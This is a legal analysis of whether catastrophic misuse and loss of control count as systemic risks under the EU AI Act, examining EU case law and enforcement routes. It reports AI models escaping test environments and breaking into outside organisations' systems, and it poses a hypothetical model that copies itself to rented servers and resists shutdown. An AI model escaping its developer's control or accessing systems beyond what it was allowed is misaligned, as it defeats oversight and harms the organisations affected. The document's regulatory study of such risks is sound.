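A critic who says the Code is voluntary in name only could fairly cite the sea-border case. But the border guidelines had to go into every operational plan, whereas the AI Act doesn't oblige any provider to include the Code's list in its risk assessment. The critic's argument would be much stronger if the Commission fined a company for ignoring an entry on the list without showing that the risk met the definition in Article 3(65).

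Palumbo mainly criticizes the Act itself. If he is right, the Act is flawed because it makes companies manage such vaguely described risks at all, and a better-written Code would not fix that. The Court probably would not go so far. A company that examines its own product is not exercising public power the way a border guard does. Legislators also often use broad terms, and here they set several conditions that a court can apply.

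The closest ruling so far is the General Court's rejection of Amazon's challenge to the Digital Services Act. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, the judges accepted that the duties on large platforms interfere with the freedom to conduct a business and may be costly. They upheld the duties because legislators have broad discretion over complex political, economic and social choices, and only "manifestly inappropriate" measures are unlawful. The judges were assessing whether the burden was proportionate, so the ruling doesn't resolve Palumbo's point about who should make the choices. It does suggest that they are not opposed to systemic-risk duties as such.

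Palumbo's argument is also much weaker for catastrophic risks than for others. To reduce the risk of manipulation, a provider may have to decide which political messages its model should refuse to write, and people reasonably disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. There is no similar dispute about whether an epidemic harms public health. Refusing to help someone make a pathogen may hinder some legitimate research, but it hardly requires a company to settle a contested question of public values. Preventing a model from escaping its developer's servers restricts no one's rights, except perhaps the developer's freedom to run its business.

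The quiet takeover of tax and benefit offices is the exception. Whether it harms "society as a whole" is a political question about how much a democracy should depend on a machine. Palumbo's objection would be harder to answer if the Commission relied only on such an outcome to classify loss of control as a systemic risk.

### Carey's argument

Carey is more concerned with who writes the rules than with the treaties. He argues that the legislators have delegated the definition, scope and identification of systemic risk to more than a thousand interested parties, including the companies whose models create the risk. Because these companies have most of the technical expertise, he expects them to narrow the concept to dangers that engineers can measure. Citing research on online gambling, he also warns that an industry can use a code to develop its own morality.

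The drafts give him some support. The chairs held special workshops for providers, and one of their criteria in December 2024 was whether existing work, including by providers, had shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed. Companies could therefore influence what counted as systemic by choosing what to study. The final list also resembles what leading companies were already testing for.

The specificity requirement explains the changes to the list better than measurability does, because weak models can discriminate but can't escape human control. The list kept loss of control and dropped discrimination, the opposite of what we'd expect if the companies had reduced it to what engineers can easily quantify. Researchers have tested software for discrimination for years, for example by changing the name on a job application and comparing the results. Loss of control is far harder to measure,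 since nobody has seen a model remain permanently beyond human reach.

Carey also overstates what the private parties received. Hundreds of them commented, but the independent chairs wrote the text, and according to the December draft, the chairs had no financial interest in the companies. Meta took part and still rejected the result. Most importantly, Article 3(65) has not changed since the drafting began. The participants influenced the first detailed answer to which risks are systemic, which is a considerable advantage in practice, but they did not get the power to give the final answer.

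His concern would be more serious if the AI Office treated the Code's list of systemic risks as complete. Companies would then have helped write the full list of risks they must look for, and a new risk might stay off it for years. The Code guards against this by requiring signatories to look for other systemic risks, but this safeguard depends on the AI Office checking that they do.

### What general validity would change

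The Code could become more than a voluntary text. Article 56(6), as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets uniform conditions for applying a law. Representatives of the member states vote on the act before the Commission adopts it.

In July 2025, CSET expected the Commission to adopt an implementing act for the Code, but there is no sign that it has. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but an adequacy assessment is not an implementing act. A year later, in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the legislators still described such codes as having "limited legal effect".

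It is also unclear what general validity would mean. It could make the Code compulsory for every provider, including Meta, or it could only allow any provider anywhere in the EU to rely on the Code. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses the same phrase for codes of conduct in Article 40(9), and joining those codes remains voluntary. This favours the second reading, as does the AI Act's statement that providers "may rely on" codes.

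If general validity made the Code compulsory, its list of systemic risks would be much easier to challenge. An implementing act may add detail to a law, but the Court held in Parliament v Commission (C-65/13, 2014) that it may not amend or supplement the law, even on minor points. The Commission could probably specify that help with making a pathogen is a systemic risk when it meets the conditions in Article 3(65), but it could not lawfully require companies to treat listed risks as systemic when they don't meet those conditions.

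Dyson's dispute with the Commission over vacuum cleaners shows how such a challenge can succeed. An EU directive required energy labels to show how much power a product consumes "during use". The Commission then adopted rules under which laboratories tested vacuum cleaners with empty dust containers. Dyson objected that people use vacuum cleaners with dust in them, and that some models lose suction as they fill up. In 2018 the General Court annulled the rules because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the directive.

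Article 3(65) is at least as central to the duties on systemic risk as the words "during use" were to the energy label. A compulsory CBRN entry would be fairly safe from legal challenge, since it stays close to recital 110 and describes attacks whose effects on health and trade are easy to show. A compulsory entry on loss of control would be more exposed, because its wording covers models that nobody can shut down even if they harm nobody. The Commission could remove most of that weakness by restoring the chairs' December 2024 link between loss of control and public safety and other systemic risks.

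## How could the question reach a court, and how might the court decide?

No court has interpreted Article 3(65), and by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any decision that would let a company contest the Commission's reading of the definition. A provider that disagrees with that reading can get a ruling from the EU courts only after the Commission takes a decision against it, or when a national judge needs the answer to settle a dispute.

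### Suing over a Commission decision

Article 263 TFEU lets a company ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul a decision addressed to it. The company has two months and ten days to sue. Whoever loses can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. A company that misses the deadline is bound by the decision, because under TWD (C-188/92, 1994) it can't challenge it later in a national court.

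Not every step the Commission takes is a decision in this sense. In IBM v Commission (60/81, 1981), IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul the letter in which the Commission opened competition proceedings and set out its objections. The Court refused to hear the case because the letter only prepared a decision and did not yet change IBM's legal position. If the Commission opened formal proceedings against an AI company, it too would have to wait for the outcome before going to court.

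A provider could, for example, challenge the designation of its model after the Commission rejects its argument that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks. The closest precedent is ByteDance v Commission (T-1077/23, 2024), under the Digital Markets Act. That law presumes that companies above a certain size are "gatekeepers", but lets them present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to the contrary, a phrase that Article 52(2) of the AI Act also uses. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms. The General Court upheld the designation because ByteDance's arguments did not cast enough doubt on the presumption. An AI provider would face a similar burden. Since one systemic risk of any kind justifies designation, the court could dismiss the provider's case without addressing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

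An order under Article 93 would raise the definition of systemic risk much more directly. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", so the Commission would have to name the risk and explain why it is systemic. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, so a court would almost certainly agree to review such a request. These cases may be rare at first. Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers were due to take effect.

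Suing doesn't suspend an order. The provider would have to ask separately for interim relief and show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. In 2023 Amazon asked for a pause in two of its duties under the Digital Services Act, keeping a public archive of advertisements and offering recommendations that don't rely on profiling, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued General Court interim ruling in Amazon lawsuit against European Commission*. The General Court's president suspended the archive duty, but in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this, finding that the public interest outweighed Amazon's commercial losses. A company that wanted to keep selling a model suspected of helping with pathogens would probably have a weaker case for interim relief than Amazon did.

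Many disputes will never reach a court, because Article 93 also lets the Commission accept a provider's promises and make them binding. In 2024 TikTok ended an investigation under the Digital Services Act by permanently withdrawing a rewards programme from the EU. A similar settlement under the AI Act would not clarify the meaning of Article 3(65).

The last kind of decision is a fine under Article 101. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, hear its answer, and show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. If the provider sues, the Court has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so it can cancel, reduce or increase it. Increases are rare, but BASF's challenge to a cartel fine of nearly €35 million ended in 2007 with an increase of €54,000. This power covers only the amount, so the judges can't supply new reasons for finding an infringement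 if the Commission's own reasons fail.

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or failing to report an incident, and none of these fines requires interpreting Article 3(65). Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. A fine for the missing report would depend on what counts as a "serious incident". It would be easier to defend in court than a fine for ignoring loss of control, which is a reason to expect the Commission to start there.

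### A question from a national court

Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, but a national court may still have to interpret them. Suppose an escaped model disables a hospital's computers in Lyon and a patient is injured. The patient sues the developer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under that directive, judges presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. The patient says the developer broke Article 55 by never testing whether the model could escape. The developer replies that loss of control isn't a systemic risk, so it had no duty to test for it.

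The French court could then pause the case and ask the Court of Justice what Article 3(65) means. A court whose judgments nobody can appeal normally has to ask. The Court of Justice would interpret the definition, and the French judges would apply the answer to the facts.

The patient might lose for other reasons. Article 55 may not count as a product safety rule of this kind. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, also points out that a manufacturer can argue under the directive that it did not willingly let the product leave its control. That defence was written with stolen goods in mind, and it would be odd if it protected a developer whose product had escaped on its own.

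A competitor might also sue. In Muñoz (C-253/00, 2002), a grape grower complained that a rival was selling grapes under the wrong variety name, in breach of an EU regulation. The Court of Justice held that traders must be able to enforce such rules against each other in civil courts. An AI company that pays for expensive tests might bring a similar claim against one that skips them, although Article 55 more obviously protects the public than fair competition.

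Private lawsuits can move quickly. A legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, but the suit relies on California's computer crime law, and a California court can't refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

### Why the Code and the Guidelines are hard to attack

A company that objects to the Code's list of risks might sue over the list itself, but it would almost certainly fail. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a 2014 Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers, arguing that the Commission had no power to adopt it. In Belgium v Commission (C-16/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice held that nobody can seek to annul a genuine recommendation, because it has no binding effects. The Court left room for challenges to texts that are recommendations in name only, but the Code and the Guidelines don't seem to be such texts.

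Guidelines that cannot be challenged directly can still reach the Court of Justice through a national court, as happened in FBF (C-911/19, 2021). The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products for ordinary customers. When the French banking regulator announced that it would follow them, the French banking federation challenged the announcement in France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid. The judges confirmed that the federation could not have challenged the guidelines directly, but agreed to review them because a national court had asked. They checked strictly whether the agency had stayed within its powers, and found that it had.

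This route suits a bank better than an AI company. National authorities supervise banks, so there was a French announcement to challenge. The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself, which leaves a national court with few occasions to ask about the Guidelines. The Code is even harder to challenge, because independent experts wrote it and national courts can question the validity only of acts by EU institutions and bodies. A provider might challenge the Commission's confirmation that the Code is adequate, but that confirmation doesn't oblige the provider to do anything.

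In practice, the provider would challenge a decision that relied on the Code. The Commission could not then defend a misreading of Article 3(65) by pointing to guidance it had published or approved. But a provider that had relied on the Guidelines would have a decent defence if the Commission later changed its mind. In Dansk Rørindustri (C-189/02 P, 2005), a cartel case, the Court held that the Commission can't depart from its own published rules of conduct without good reasons.

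### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some were about the safety of the most advanced models, others about copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

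The safety questions covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Office is therefore already asking about loss of control, even if it hasn't yet taken a legal position on it in a decision.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the Hugging Face break-in and a test in which an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.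 Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, two MEPs and several researchers urge EU leaders to take stronger measures, up to fines and removal from the market.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

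If the Commission brings that charge, it will have to specify which systemic risk the companies failed to assess. The obvious candidates are loss of control and cyber offence, which are both among the four risks on the Code's list. Cyber offence applies because the agents broke into other organisations' computers. The Commission would be wise to rely on both risks, though a court could then uphold a fine because of the cyberattacks without ruling on loss of control.

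Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him and an unnamed Commission official, who said "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

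The official's argument is weak because a model can affect the Union market without being placed on it. An effect on that market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but the Act applies to a model because its provider has placed it on the market. The Commission made a better argument when it told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That argument works for models the company sells, or will later sell, in the EU, but it doesn't settle the dispute over models that stay in-house.

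### What the General Court decided in Amazon and Zalando

The most detailed EU judgment on systemic risk outside finance is the General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), case T-367/23, in which Amazon challenged the Commission's decision to designate its store a "very large online platform". Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, must assess and reduce systemic risks. Amazon accepted that its store had that many users but argued that the threshold was unlawful, because it imposed these duties on marketplaces and so violated Amazon's fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business.

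The Commission replied that Amazon couldn't challenge the duties in a case about its designation. The judges disagreed because a company that challenges a decision can also challenge the law it was based on, and this decision applied the threshold that triggered the duties.

Amazon argued that marketplaces can't pose systemic risks because, unlike banks, they don't depend on each other and so form no "system". The General Court answered that the Digital Services Act has a different aim, which is to protect "society as a whole" from risks that might reach a large share of the EU's population. It therefore didn't matter that marketplaces were independent of each other.

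Amazon also argued that the advertisements and reviews on its site were mostly about products and so posed little threat to elections or public health. In response, the judges cited Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigns, misleading claims and pictures of children cycling without helmets. Those bans made it hard for Amazon to argue that nobody would use the site for such things. Similarly, an AI developer that has published a policy for preventing its models from escaping will have trouble convincing a court that an escape was unforeseeable.

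The judges upheld the duties despite their cost, because they gave the legislators wide discretion and found no manifest error in the view that large marketplaces may cause systemic risks. It wasn't enough for Amazon to show that milder rules were possible. A trade association supporting Amazon argued that the duties were vague, but the judges said it hadn't shown how vagueness stopped the duties from protecting consumers. The judges dismissed the whole case in November 2025, almost 31 months after the designation. At that pace, a company that challenged an AI Act decision taken in the summer of 2027 would get its first judgment in early 2030.

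The General Court had already ruled against the fashion retailer Zalando in September 2025 (T-348/23). Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando's status as very large online platform under DSA* explains that the Commission had counted more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando argued that only the section for outside sellers should count. But Zalando couldn't show which users had seen those sellers' offers, so the judges let the Commission count them all. A court may likewise hold missing data against an AI company that was best placed to collect it, and a provider that never tested its model will find it hard to prove that the model is harmless.

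Neither judgment is final. Zalando has appealed (C-724/25 P) on six grounds, including that the General Court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). Two appeals are pending in the Amazon case. The Commission filed one (C-47/26 P) even though it won. It wants the Court of Justice to rule that Amazon shouldn't have been able to challenge the law in this way, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). The other appeal (C-40/26 P) is presumably Amazon's. If the Commission succeeds, an AI company might have to wait for a decision enforcing Article 55 before it could argue that the article is unlawful.

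### The dispute over what Amazon means

Scholars disagree about how much the Amazon judgment changed. In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, a post for the DSA Observatory research project, Palumbo concludes that the General Court rejected the comparison with finance. In his view, scale and impact now decide whether a risk is systemic, and connections between companies matter only if they increase the risk's scale or impact. He also thinks the judges hinted that the list of risks in the Digital Services Act (DSA) is complete.

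In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) replies that the judges rejected only one use of the comparison. He accepts that a platform can pose systemic risks without belonging to an interconnected system. But he argues that the law resembles banking supervision, because it singles out the largest companies, makes them act before harm occurs and gives the legislators wide discretion. He also thinks the judges left open whether the list is complete.

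The two agree about what the word "systemic" no longer requires, so they differ less than they seem to. Stanescu is more convincing on the list, because the judges in Amazon's case didn't have to decide whether the list was complete. That point hardly matters for AI models, since recital 110 expressly presents its own examples as incomplete.

### How far the judgment carries over to AI

A provider is unlikely to succeed by arguing that a single AI model isn't a "system". That argument failed under the Digital Services Act, and Article 3(65) doesn't mention a system either. But a provider could argue that the AI Act does require something like contagion, because the risk must be able to spread along the value chain. The Amazon judgment doesn't remove that condition, or the one about the Union market, because the Digital Services Act has neither.

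The judgment is more useful on "society as a whole", a phrase that also appears in Article 3(65). If a court applied the General Court's explanation, harm to society would have to be capable of affecting a significant part of the EU's population. A quiet takeover of tax and benefit offices could meet that test if it happened in several countries, but not if it was limited to one town. The judges also referred to risks that "could" affect people, which would help an argument about disasters that haven't happened.

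The larger difference is in what the judges had to review. Amazon attacked a choice made by Parliament and the Council, and courts rarely overturn those. A provider fined under the AI Act would normally attack the Commission's application of the law, which courts examine more closely. (If it argued instead that the legislators had delegated too much, it would be in Amazon's position.)

The judges would interpret Article 3(65) without deferring to the Commission. They would give it more leeway on technical questions, such as how likely a model is to escape, but would still check its evidence. In Commission v Tetra Laval (C-12/03 P, 2005), the Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles because of how it predicted the merged company would behave. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that judges must check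 whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. A prediction about an AI model would have to meet the same standard, even though the precautionary case law lets the Commission act before the science is certain.

### Does a fine need a clearer rule?

Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing people for something that was not an offence when they did it. EU courts infer from this that the law must define offences clearly, and they apply that requirement to large fines on companies too. In Könecke (117/83, 1984), the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

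A provider's lawyers would stress that Article 3(65) doesn't mention loss of control, that its language versions differ in meaning, and that the Commission has paraphrased it in different ways in its own explanations. Zalando made a similar complaint about the Digital Services Act, saying that the lack of clear definitions undermined legal certainty, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025).

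The usual reply is that professionals can take legal advice. Cantoni v France (1996) concerned a supermarket manager convicted in France of selling vitamin C and other products that only pharmacies could sell. The law defined "medicinal product" in general terms, and French courts disagreed about whether vitamin C was one. The European Court of Human Rights still found the law clear enough, because a professional with good legal advice would have known he was running a risk. In AC-Treuhand (C-194/14 P, 2015), the Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to a consulting firm that had organised meetings for a cartel without selling any of the products. The Court held that the firm should have expected its conduct to be illegal, even though the EU courts had never ruled on such a case before it took part.

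AI companies employ specialists who know more about these risks than the Commission does, and they can afford lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which lists loss of control, so they can't plausibly claim that they didn't expect the Commission's view. Meta could make that claim slightly more plausibly because it refused to sign. But a company can know the Commission's view and still be unsure what the law requires.

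Legal advice helps only if a good lawyer could have predicted the answer, or at least the danger. A lawyer today would say that an advanced model's help with pathogens could be a systemic risk, but that nobody knows whether the Act covers an agent that has only ever run in a test environment in California. The clear-rule argument is therefore more useful for contesting the Act's scope than its definition of systemic risk.

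Even if the argument fails, it may reduce the fine. The Commission's first fine against AC-Treuhand, in 2003, was only €1,000 because the legal question was new. In a later case, the firm had to pay €348,000.

### How each side would argue the misuse case

The Commission could fine a provider for releasing an advanced model without testing whether it can help people make pathogens, even if nobody has used the model to start an epidemic.

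The provider's counsel would not dispute that epidemics harm public health. She would first rely on the Act's German text on what has to spread along the value chain. She would then cite the laboratory trial with novices and argue that, if the best public experiment shows no clear effect, the Commission can't call the danger specific to advanced models.

Counsel for the Commission would answer that her reading of the German text would leave the definition without effect, and that the trial tested models from 2025 and didn't rule out a large effect. His main point would be that the duty covers "possible" systemic risks. The provider could have relied on its own test results if it had run any tests, and, as in Zalando, a rule that rewarded a company for not collecting the data would be strange.

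The Commission would very probably win. As a rough estimate, its chances are nine in ten on whether the definition can cover this risk. The main uncertainty is what has to spread along the value chain, because no court has dealt with that condition and one that read it literally could rule against the Commission. The Commission's chances would be worse if the provider had tested its model properly and found that it gave almost no help. The dispute would then be about the evidence, and under Tetra Laval the Commission would need better evidence than the provider's.

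### How each side would argue the control case

Suppose the Commission fines a developer that sells its model in the EU but never tested whether the model could escape or resist shutdown. The model has since copied itself to rented servers, where it is still running.

The developer's counsel would argue that nobody has been hurt, that a model in the wrong place is an embarrassment, and that the Commission can predict a catastrophe only by relying on a chain of guesses. She would also argue that Article 3(65) concerns capabilities, whereas her client is accused of building a model with bad tendencies.

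The Commission would need to show only one credible kind of harm that meets the definition. The obvious choice is an escaped model that shuts down hospitals or ports for several days, and as evidence it could cite the incidents of 2026 and the damage done by earlier malware. It wouldn't have to prove that a model could take over the world, or even that this one was about to do anything. If the other side raised the model's tendencies, the Commission would reply that only a capable model can act on them. Its counsel would do well to leave out the most dramatic scenarios, and also the quiet takeover of government offices, which would invite an unnecessary debate about politics.

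The Commission would probably win this case too, though with perhaps a three in four chance. The judges might accept that loss of control can be a systemic risk and still annul the fine because the Commission had explained its evidence badly. The Commission would then lose, but the judgment would still usefully answer the legal question. Or the judges might find the chain from escape to disaster too speculative to justify a fine, although each new incident makes that less likely.

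If the developer had never sold the model or used it in the EU, it would have a better than even chance of winning. Its counsel could argue that the Act didn't apply, or didn't apply clearly enough to justify a fine. A court that agreed would have no reason to interpret the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).
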